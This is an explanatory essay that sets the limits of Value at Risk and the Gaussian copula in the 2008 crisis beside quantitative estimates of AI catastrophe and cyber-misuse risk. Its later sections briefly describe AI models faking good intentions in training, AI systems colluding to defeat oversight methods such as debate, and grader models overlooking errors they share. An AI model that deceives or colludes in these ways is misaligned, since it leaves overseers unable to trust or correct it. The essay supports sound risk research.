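# Value at Risk, the 2008 crisis and quantitative estimates of AI catastrophe

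## What Value at Risk measures, and what an AI risk estimate measures

Value at Risk (VaR) is a statistical measure of how much money a portfolio could lose over a short period. Banks adopted it in the 1990s, and by 2007 large banks usually used it to state their trading risk. Over the next two years, many of those banks lost far more on mortgage-backed securities than they had expected from their risk figures, and their reliance on VaR became a disputed cause of the financial crisis. VaR's best-known critic, Nassim Nicholas Taleb, is a former options trader who wrote *Fooled by Randomness* (2001) and *The Black Swan* (2007). In 1996 he began calling on banks to abandon such measures, arguing that nobody can know the probability of the rare losses that matter most.

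Researchers now make numerical estimates of another kind of rare loss, the harm that advanced AI might do. The most extreme harm is AI catastrophe, meaning mass deaths, permanent loss of human control or extinction. How far the objection to VaR applies to these estimates depends on what each one measures and what goes into it.

### VaR as a quantile

Suppose a bank reports a one-day 99% VaR of $1 million. Its portfolio should lose more than $1 million on one trading day out of 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so the bank should expect two or three such days a year, which risk managers call exceptions. Mathematically, VaR is a quantile. If L is tomorrow's loss, the 99% VaR is the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) is at most 1%.

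The definition specifies how often losses exceed $1 million, but not by how much. One portfolio might lose $1.1 million on each of its bad days, while another loses $1.1 million on nine bad days out of ten and $100 million on the tenth. Both can have a VaR of exactly $1 million. But their expected shortfall, the average of the losses that exceed VaR, is $1.1 million for the first portfolio and about $11 million for the second.

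### Two ways to compute it

The two common methods both start from recent prices. Richard Bookstaber, who had overseen firm-wide risk at Salomon Brothers in the 1990s, gave a US House subcommittee a simplified recipe that contains both (*Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, 2009). The bank lists its positions, collects their daily returns for the past 250 trading days, and works out what the portfolio would have gained or lost on each day. It then ranks the days, and the 25th-worst gives the loss that the portfolio should exceed with 10% probability. For a 99% VaR, the cutoff falls between the second-worst and third-worst days, so the figure depends on two or three days.

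The other method fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to the same returns. A normal distribution needs only an average and a standard deviation, and over one day the average is close to zero, so the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. For example, a portfolio might hold two positions, each with a daily standard deviation of $300,000. If they move independently, the portfolio's standard deviation is about $424,000 and its VaR about $1 million. If they always move together, the standard deviation is $600,000 and the VaR $1.4 million. The bank therefore has to estimate the correlations between positions as well as their standard deviations. The normal distribution also fixes the size of the worst losses relative to VaR, so expected shortfall at the 99% level is always about 15% above VaR, whatever the portfolio holds.

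Under either method, the result depends heavily on the choice of which past days to include. A replay of the past cannot produce a loss worse than the worst day in that window. A normal curve fitted to a calm year has a small standard deviation, so it gives a small VaR. During the crisis David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, described a mortgage trade whose VaR rose from $1 million to $6 million within a week.

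A longer window has limited benefit. Bookstaber gave the example of two assets that moved together for half of the period and in opposite directions for the other half. Averaged over the whole period, they look unrelated even though they were related throughout, so the bank counts on diversification it does not have.

### How VaR spread

Value at Risk (VaR) began at J.P. Morgan as a way to compare and combine risks across trading desks. In the late 1980s the desks measured risk in incompatible ways, so Dennis Weatherstone, who became chairman, could not tell whether the risks in shares, bonds and currencies cancelled out or added up. A team under Till Guldimann spent about seven years developing a measure that would work for every desk. By the early 1990s Weatherstone was getting a report at 4:15 each afternoon that showed each desk's profit or loss alongside its risk. The bank also restated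 its traders' limits in VaR, which let managers compare people who traded different things.

Clients who saw the system at a conference in 1993 asked to buy it. J.P. Morgan instead gave away the method and much of the data under the name RiskMetrics, which it made a separate company in 1998. Regulators helped make VaR a standard. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required firms to publish a quantitative measure of their market risk, and VaR became the usual choice. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. The committee later reformed this rule.

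Much of VaR's appeal was that it was stated in dollars, which directors and chief executives could understand without training in statistics. But a reader in a hurry could easily mistake a 99% VaR for the most the bank could lose. Specialists understood VaR's limits. Bookstaber told the subcommittee that it would be a good choice for anyone forced to pick a single number for near-term risk, but that it cannot measure the risk of a crisis.

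### Three kinds of AI estimate

The simplest estimate of AI risk is a direct forecast. Someone who has thought about the question gives, for example, a 5% probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The figure comes from judgement rather than a formula, and two people who both say 5% may have quite different events in mind.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives a fairly careful forecast of a serious harm, though one far smaller than a catastrophe in the sense above. In 2025, GovAI surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It asked how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled when respondents were asked to suppose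 that AI had made the necessary break-in tools widely available. The survey took place before the release of Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, so the answers came before a good deal of the evidence now available.

A forecaster can also split the judgement into a chain of conditional probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow this approach from nuclear power and aerospace. For a harmful scenario they multiply three terms:

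P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

With invented values of 50%, 10% and 2%, the product is 0.1%, or one in a thousand. The multiplication is valid as long as each probability is conditional on the step before it, but it also compounds errors. If each of the three guesses is too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 27. Partly for this reason, Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose among wide probability bands, each covering roughly an order of magnitude, rather than give exact probabilities where historical data are scarce or absent.

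The most elaborate kind of estimate is a scenario model, which experts fill in and a computer simulates. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published one in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to AI-assisted hacking.

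1. Choose scenarios. The analysts combine types of attacker, target and method. Their lists for hacking allow 560 combinations, of which they kept nine, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state's best unit.
2. Build a model of each. Expected yearly damage is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. The probability of success is itself a product over the stages of an attack, such as getting into the network and gaining an administrator's rights.
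3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the risk if attackers had no useful AI.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do. The hacking study uses two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts how AI would change each quantity. For each of several benchmark tasks they suppose that an AI can solve everything up to that level of difficulty, and they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between. They discuss the answers and then estimate again.
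6. Combine the answers. The computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies them through, and repeats this many times with experts picked at random. The result is a spread of possible values for expected yearly damage.

In one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the baseline includes an estimate of how many gangs of about ten skilled people carry out such attacks. The analysts start from a guess that 700 groups and individuals are in the ransomware trade. They suppose that about 200 are gangs of the right size and that 40% of those target smaller companies, which leaves 80. Of these, 40% both steal and encrypt data, which leaves 32, and 29% of those break in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten. Their plausible range runs from one gang to 40. This baseline describes the present-day world without AI, and estimating the effect of a future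 system requires further guesses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Nine human experts estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, which took eight weeks and cost $10,000 according to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight, a language model simulated five security specialists. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario, where the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones did, in places more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall in the two scenarios where risk seemed to fall to the simulated experts, whose ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out its high end. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The human and simulated estimates differ so much that only the general direction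 of the result is believable.

The SaferAI simulation produces a distribution that looks like the one from which a bank reads off its VaR, but it shows how unsure the experts are about an average, whereas a VaR model describes how losses vary from day to day. The simulation's 95th percentile is a high estimate of the average yearly damage, and the damage in a really bad year could be far greater. The hacking study acknowledges that decision-makers might prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which is much closer to what VaR provides.

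It is also an open question whether such a model estimates risk better than experts who are asked directly for the total. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader argued that security experts would give better estimates if asked directly for the yearly damage. They can allow for attacks multiplying when they are profitable and for defenders spending more once they start to lose money, which a fixed chain of multiplications does not. The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, that each expert may picture a different scenario when asked a broad question, and that a single overall figure does not show where the risk comes from. But they granted that the gain from narrow questions might be lost when the model combines the answers, and they had not yet compared the two approaches.

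### Checking the numbers

A dispute of this sort about VaR can be tested against data. The estimate for a portfolio of 100 positions with a 250-day window uses 25,000 observed price changes, and every evening the bank learns whether the day's loss exceeded the VaR figure, which counts as an exception. If a 99% VaR is right and exceptions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a year is about three in 10,000, so a bank that counts ten has good reason to think its model is wrong. The count tests how often losses exceed VaR but doesn't test how large they are.

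No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past outcomes from which to compute its probability and no daily results to compare with a forecast. Estimates of lesser harms are easier to check. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from hacking and yearly figures show no rise, someone should re-examine the model. When SaferAI wrote its summary, it had not yet tested its models against real incidents. For loss of human control, even the third of the six steps is difficult, because there is no level of that risk without AI to use as a starting point.

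The best precedent for quantifying AI risk without a record of catastrophes is WASH-1400, a study the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first systematic attempt to calculate the probability of severe reactor accidents. The commission partly rejected its findings in 1979, but *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* recounts that the study had traced much of the danger to seemingly minor faults, and that the Three Mile Island accident began with faults of that kind the same year. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a limit to this precedent. Engineers can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a modern AI system in that way, and such a system may also fail in ways its designers never listed.

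## Why the probability of rare losses is hard to know

A bank can check a 99% VaR within a year or two, because it should see two or three exceptions a year. It can't check its estimate of a once-in-fifty-years loss this way, and Taleb based his case against VaR on this difference. In *Report on The Risks of Financial Modeling, VaR and the Economic Breakdown*, his written testimony to the House subcommittee in September 2009, he argued that the rarer an event is, the harder it is to compute its probability and the larger its consequences; the estimate is therefore least reliable where the most money is at stake.

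The arithmetic supports him even if losses follow a normal curve. Suppose a bank reports a VaR of $1 million, but the true standard deviation is 10% higher than its estimate, which can easily happen after a calm year. Losses above $1 million will come 1.7 times as often as the bank expects, losses above $2 million seven times as often, and losses above $3 million about 75 times as often.

Taleb also denied that past disasters are a guide to the next one. Many risk models used the crash of October 1987, when the US stock market fell by more than 20% in a day, as their worst case. But a model built the day before that crash would have had a much milder worst case. He called expected shortfall "equally defective" for the same reason. It is estimated from the few losses beyond VaR that the bank has seen, and the loss that would change the average most may not have happened yet. He also distrusted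 stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in an imagined crisis, because people tend to imagine too small a crisis.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) reserves "black swan" for an event outside what a particular person can expect and model. A rare and very large loss that the person's model allows for is only a "grey swan" to them. The same event can be a black swan for one observer and not for another, as a turkey's slaughter is for the turkey but not for the butcher. Fat tails make black swans more damaging, but someone who switches to a fat-tailed distribution can still be surprised by one.

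### The same VaR with two different tails

Suppose two portfolios both have a one-day 99% VaR of $1 million. The first has normally distributed losses. The second has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, which means that beyond $1 million, each doubling of the loss makes it eight times rarer:

P(L > x) = 1% × (x / $1 million)⁻³

With 250 trading days in a year, the average wait for a loss of each size is as follows.

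| Loss in one day | Normal tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 million | 100 trading days | 100 trading days |
| More than $2 million | 2,400 years | 3 years |
| More than $5 million | longer than the age of the universe | 50 years |
| More than $10 million | longer than the age of the universe | 400 years |

Expected shortfall shows little of this gap, at about $1.15 million for the normal portfolio and $1.5 million for the other. The second figure follows from the fact that, for a power law with exponent α, the average loss beyond a threshold is the threshold times α/(α − 1).

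The bank can't tell the two portfolios apart by counting exceptions, since both produce two or three a year. A $2 million loss would be strong evidence of a fat tail, but the bank has to wait three years on average to see one. Even then it would not know the exponent. If the exponent is 2 rather than 3, a $10 million loss comes every 40 years instead of every 400, and expected shortfall is $2 million. Of the ten or so exceptions expected over four years, typically one would exceed $2 million if the exponent is 3, and two or three would if it is 2. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. The economists Jon Danielsson and Chen Zhou found in a 2016 paper, summarised in Macrosynergy's *The risks in statistical risk measures*, that estimates of VaR and expected shortfall would need half a century of daily data to behave as statistical theory predicts.

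Danielsson also compares the normal curve with real prices in VoxEU's *Here be dragons* (2017). Since 1928 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, has had a daily standard deviation of 1.1%. Under a normal curve, someone with $1,000 in the index should lose $45 in a day about once in a thousand years. A loss of about $47 came roughly once a year, and on 19 October 1987 the loss was $229. Danielsson's statistical alternative is extreme value theory, which uses the largest observations in a sample to estimate the shape of the tail beyond them. Its estimates come much closer to the historical record, but he warns that they depend on strong assumptions that are likely to fail in practice.

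### The losses of 2007

In August 2007, David Viniar of Goldman Sachs had to explain why one of the bank's main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean a once-in-100,000-years event. In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur under a normal distribution. A loss of five standard deviations would occur on one day in about 14,000 years, and a loss of eight less than once in the history of the universe. A loss of 25 would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years, with a probability comparable to winning the British lottery 21 or 22 times in a row. They concluded that Goldman was either incredibly unlucky or incompetent.

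They anticipated the reply that real losses have fat tails, but dismissed it too quickly, arguing that moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference to a probability that small. In the example above, 25 of the normal portfolio's standard deviations come to $10.7 million, and the power-law portfolio loses that much about once in 500 years. A fat tail can therefore account for one such day, but not for several in a row if each day is independent of the last. A more likely explanation is that the estimated standard deviation was far too low because it came from a calm period, and that turbulent days tend to follow one another.

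Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve until 2006, gave Congress a similar diagnosis. He said the models generally used data from the previous two decades, which he called a period of euphoria, and that banks would have held much more capital if the models had included periods of stress. If Greenspan is right, better data could have fixed the models. Taleb thinks no data could fix them, because the next crisis will differ from every crisis on record, however long the record is. The events of 2007 fit both views, since both imply that a model built on calm years will fail.

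### What VaR's defenders reply

VaR's defenders say critics fault it for failing at something it was never meant to do. The House Committee on Science and Technology's hearing record, *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (2010), cites the economist Philippe Jorion, who had debated Taleb in 1997. Jorion held that the purpose of VaR is "not to describe the worst possible outcomes". He also thought calculating it was useful in itself, because a bank must first find out what risks it has. In *Blame the models*, Danielsson (2008) partly agrees. He considers risk models useful for frequent small losses but not for events that threaten the financial system. But he also found that the most common models gave very inconsistent VaR forecasts even in what may be the easiest case.

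Another defence is that VaR can be useful when it fails. Aaron Brown, a former risk manager at Morgan Stanley, valued the times when losses began to exceed VaR regularly, because this meant either that the calculation was wrong or that the market was no longer behaving normally. Goldman's mortgage business, for example, lost money ten days in a row in December 2006. The sums were small, but Goldman routinely compared its daily results with its risk models, and about 15 managers met to review every position. They sold or hedged much of the bank's exposure to mortgages, and so avoided the early losses that hit its rivals. This is one bank's account of its own success, and the managers relied on judgement as well as on the models. Brown also said risk measures had pointed to growing danger for two years before the crisis, while firms took on more risk.

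One risk manager told Taleb that VaR was like an aircraft's altimeter, which has some error but no pilot would give up. Taleb answered that an altimeter's errors follow a normal curve, so a pilot can allow for them, whereas nobody knows how large VaR's errors are. They disagreed partly about which days matter. The 99 ordinary days out of 100 are most of the job for a trader setting positions each morning, but they may hardly matter to whether the bank survives.

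Mother Jones' *VaR and the Black Swan* raises a different objection to Taleb, that busts like that of 2008 come at least once a decade and so are not black swans. Taleb's testimony partly supports this, since it lists 1982 and 1991 as earlier years in which banks lost everything they had earned. But the objection does little to defend VaR. A decade has about 2,500 trading days, so a once-a-decade loss lies well beyond the 99% level. It is also likely to be missing from the data if, as was common, the model uses only the previous two years.

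### Rare failures of AI systems

Developers who test AI systems also have too few observations of rare events. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5% (0.9997^10,000). The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000, but not that it is much lower. At that rate, a system that handles a million requests a day would fail about 300 times a day. This upper limit applies only if the tests resemble the requests that the system gets in use.

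Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from the same number of prompts. An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced the bad behaviour. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, instead estimated the probability that each prompt would produce it. A model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it. They then used extreme value theory in three steps:

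1. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p). In theory, the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.
3. Fit that line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

With 1,000 prompts, for example, a developer can estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 will be. The main experiments used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings the figure was 72%, but some of the remaining forecasts were so far off that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. They also tried fitting a bell curve to all the scores, as a bank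 might with its returns, but that method underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

These results are good evidence that extrapolation can work over a limited range. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas widely used models handle billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also drew their test prompts and simulated real-world prompts from the same source. In practice, people who want to misuse a model change their approach when it refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The method cannot account for either change, just as a bank's past returns don't reflect a new kind of crisis.

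AI systems also change faster than most things people insure. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months. They argue that insurers' usual models, which rely on past claims, will always lag behind. The worst incidents seem to be getting more severe too. In 2022 a typical example was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 there were lawsuits over deaths.

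### Estimating the probability of extinction

Tests, however many are run, do not directly give a probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to justify such a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail.

The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does with accidents. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that even events that look unique belong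 to some broader class. For example, a Greek exit from the euro would also have been a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works in geopolitics, but they think extinction caused by AI is much less like any past event.

The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a theory, which is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. This extrapolates into the tail, but the physics of impacts stays the same while the data accumulate. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates do not address whether people could control it.

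That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people selected for their accuracy on earlier questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mainly reflect how worried each group is. At least one group must be badly wrong, and the participants did not establish which in months of argument, though the gap doesn't prove that every estimate is worthless.

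Past accuracy also cannot show which forecaster to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If each is scored on a different set of events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. If both answer the same questions, the figure for the first rule falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than anyone will ever answer. Under that rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err on the high side. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

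### Whether it happens and how bad it is

Taleb's mathematics of tails applies less directly to extinction than to trading losses, because extinction either happens or does not. *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant* (Taleb, 2009) separates yes-or-no outcomes from those where the size of the result matters, and warns about the second group when the tails are fat. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) states that yes-or-no forecasts are "not particularly prone to model error".

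According to Taleb, Morgan Stanley set up trades in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in the property market. The trades would gain from a mild fall in prices but lose heavily from a severe one. Property prices did collapse, and the bank lost $10 billion. It had correctly forecast that the market would collapse but had not allowed for how large the collapse might be.

Most harms from AI also vary in size. Respondents to the GovAI survey estimated the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage, but not how far the damage might exceed that amount. If damage followed a power law with an exponent of 1.16, which Taleb matches to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the average attack above that threshold would cost more than $70 billion. Mass deaths could likewise number in the thousands or the billions. The lesson from finance applies fully to these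 harms, because a probability without a distribution of severity leaves out much of the risk.

The shape of the tail can also matter for a yes-or-no question. In the example of the two portfolios, the probability that the bank loses more than $2 million on a given day is more than 700 times higher under the power law. Taleb's reassurance about yes-or-no forecasts makes sense where forecasters can check many of them against results, as with elections, but it does not help someone who extrapolates from small AI incidents to the chance of a very large one.

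A VaR figure based on calm years is likely to be too low, whereas a judgement about AI risk could be too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect overestimates. They mention that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but leave these aside because the people who want to restrict AI development are the ones citing high figures, and so must justify them. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. A government that declines to act on an estimate is also making a decision, which is sensible only if the risk is low enough. Gregg Berman of RiskMetrics defended VaR on similar grounds, saying that nobody can buy or sell anything without some expectation of how its price will move. To deal with this uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worthwhile across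 a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether those policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

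## Why failures that look independent arrive together

A bank can estimate each borrower's risk correctly and still badly underestimate the chance that many will default at once. Before 2008 this error mattered most for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells investors slices of the income from the pool. The lowest slice absorbs the first losses, and each higher slice loses money only once the one below it is wiped out, so the top slice is safe only if defaults do not cluster.

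### Li's formula

In 2000 David X. Li, who was then working at JPMorgan Chase, published a formula for the chance that two borrowers both default. The journalist Felix Salmon made it famous after the crisis. Salmon (2009), in *The formula that killed Wall Street*, prints it in this form:

Pr(T_A < 1, T_B < 1) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(1)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(1)), γ)

- T_A and T_B are the times until borrowers A and B default, so the left side is the probability that both default within a year.
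- F_A(1) and F_B(1) are the probabilities that each borrower, taken alone, defaults within a year.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a point on the normal curve. For example, 10% becomes −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point.
- Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables both fall below their points.
- γ is the correlation between those two variables.

The right side is a Gaussian copula. A copula joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, and this one does so as if two normal variables with correlation γ determined who defaults. If each borrower has a 10% chance of default, the chance that both default is 1% when γ is 0, 3.2% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

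Defaults are rare, so there is little direct evidence of how often two particular companies fail together. According to Salmon, Li took the correlation from the market prices of credit default swaps, which are insurance against a borrower's default. If insurance on A and insurance on B tended to rise in price together, the two risks were correlated. In *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (2014), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears say instead that swap prices supplied the separate probabilities F_A and F_B, and that banks at first estimated the correlation from share prices. From about 2004, banks took it from the prices of standardised CDO slices by running the formula backwards. In both accounts, the correlation came from market prices rather than records of defaults.

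For a large pool, everything depends on this number. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, had already worked out the case of very many equal loans in the late 1980s. If each loan defaults with probability p and every pair of borrowers has correlation ρ, the share of loans that default, L, follows

P(L ≤ x) = Φ([√(1 − ρ) Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)] / √ρ)

Suppose each loan has a 2% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default. With a correlation of 0.1, the top slice has about a one in two million chance of losing money. That chance rises to about one in 600 with a correlation of 0.3, and about one in 76 with 0.6. The average loss on the pool is the same in all three cases.

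### Tail dependence

Another weakness of the Gaussian copula is that its tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1, so raising the correlation does not fix it. Tail dependence is the limit of the chance that one variable is extreme, given that the other is, as the threshold for "extreme" moves further out. The table compares the Gaussian copula with a t copula, in which a single random shock sometimes magnifies both variables at once. Both copulas have a correlation of 0.5, and the t copula has four degrees of freedom.

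| If A has one of its worst | Chance that B does too, Gaussian | Chance that B does too, t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of outcomes | 24% | 34% |
| 1% of outcomes | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% of outcomes | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The difference grows when more than two things have to fail. Suppose five safeguards protect against an accident, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together one time in 100,000. Now suppose a common cause, such as a power cut, disables all five 1% of the time, while each still fails 10% of the time overall. All five then fail together about one time in 100, roughly a thousand times as often.

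An engineer who checked the safeguards in pairs would see little wrong, because the correlation between the failures of any two is only about 0.09. A Gaussian copula in which all five depend on one shared factor can match each safeguard's failure rate and every pairwise correlation exactly, with a γ of about 0.22. But it puts the probability that all five fail at about 0.0006, some 16 times too low. More testing helps only slowly, because even 100 trials would leave a 37% chance of never seeing the common cause.

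### How far the formula was to blame

Salmon called Li's copula formula "instrumental in causing the unfathomable losses" of the crisis. In his account, the correlations came from less than a decade of data, during which house prices soared, and managers who could not follow the mathematics trusted a single number. Some experts had warned them, including Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, who regularly told banks that the copula was unsuitable for managing risk.

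MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in the market, 29 of them from before the summer of 2007, so the crisis could not have influenced what those interviewees said. In their companion article, *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (2014), they report that five of the modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it.

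Traders saw a flaw in the Gaussian copula every day, because a pool should have a single correlation, but to match market prices they had to assume a higher one for the top slice than for the middle slices. One possible explanation is that investors feared clustered defaults more than the model allowed. One interviewee offered another, that nobody would bother to buy the top slice for the tiny return the model implied.

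Modellers kept using the copula because it was useful in other ways. Traders at different banks could compare complicated deals by quoting correlations to each other. Risk controllers used it to judge whether a trade was properly hedged. Above all, if a bank valued a ten-year deal with the model everyone else used, accountants would let it record the expected profit on the first day, and so pay that year's bonuses out of it. A modeller with a better formula might have lost money for years while the rest of the market kept using the old one.

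The trading desks where these people worked lost a lot of money, but not enough to sink their banks. Much larger losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and AIG $33 billion. Most banks relied on the credit rating agencies to assess these CDOs. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on these securities, so their figures were largely a matter of judgement.

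A correlation of 0.3 was probably far too low, because many of these securities were themselves middle slices of mortgage pools. A large pool averages out individual misfortunes such as illness or divorce. The remaining risk is mostly that house prices fall across the country, which would make the middle slices of many pools fail together.

MacKenzie and Spears call Salmon "quite wrong" to focus on Li, since the agencies had only partly moved from older models to his. They put more weight on the agencies' use of default rates from good years, and on the decision to treat mortgage securities much like company debt. The older models were Gaussian copulas too, so this argument defends Li more than the copula. Bankers also exploited the agencies' models. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding, and so usually the riskiest, securities that would still earn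 a top rating for most of a CDO. The models thus helped cause the clustered defaults that they treated as very unlikely.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safeguards

AI companies also plan to rely on several safeguards at once. This approach, known as defence in depth, works well only if the safeguards do not all fail in the same conditions. The philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai examined how far that holds for alignment techniques, which are ways of making AI systems behave as people intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven of them:

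- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
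- Iterated amplification: a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

They then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
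| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to fake good intentions | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
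| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five weaknesses, so combining them may add little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but would be costly. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's gaps. Both still have the last weakness in the table, which is also the most common.

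The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. For instance, they list iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also list possible common causes without giving probabilities, and nobody knows how likely each one is. This matters because in the example of the five safeguards, almost the whole answer came from the 1% chance of a common cause.

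### Do language models make the same mistakes?

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether language models make the same mistakes. This matters because developers often use one model to check another, which helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

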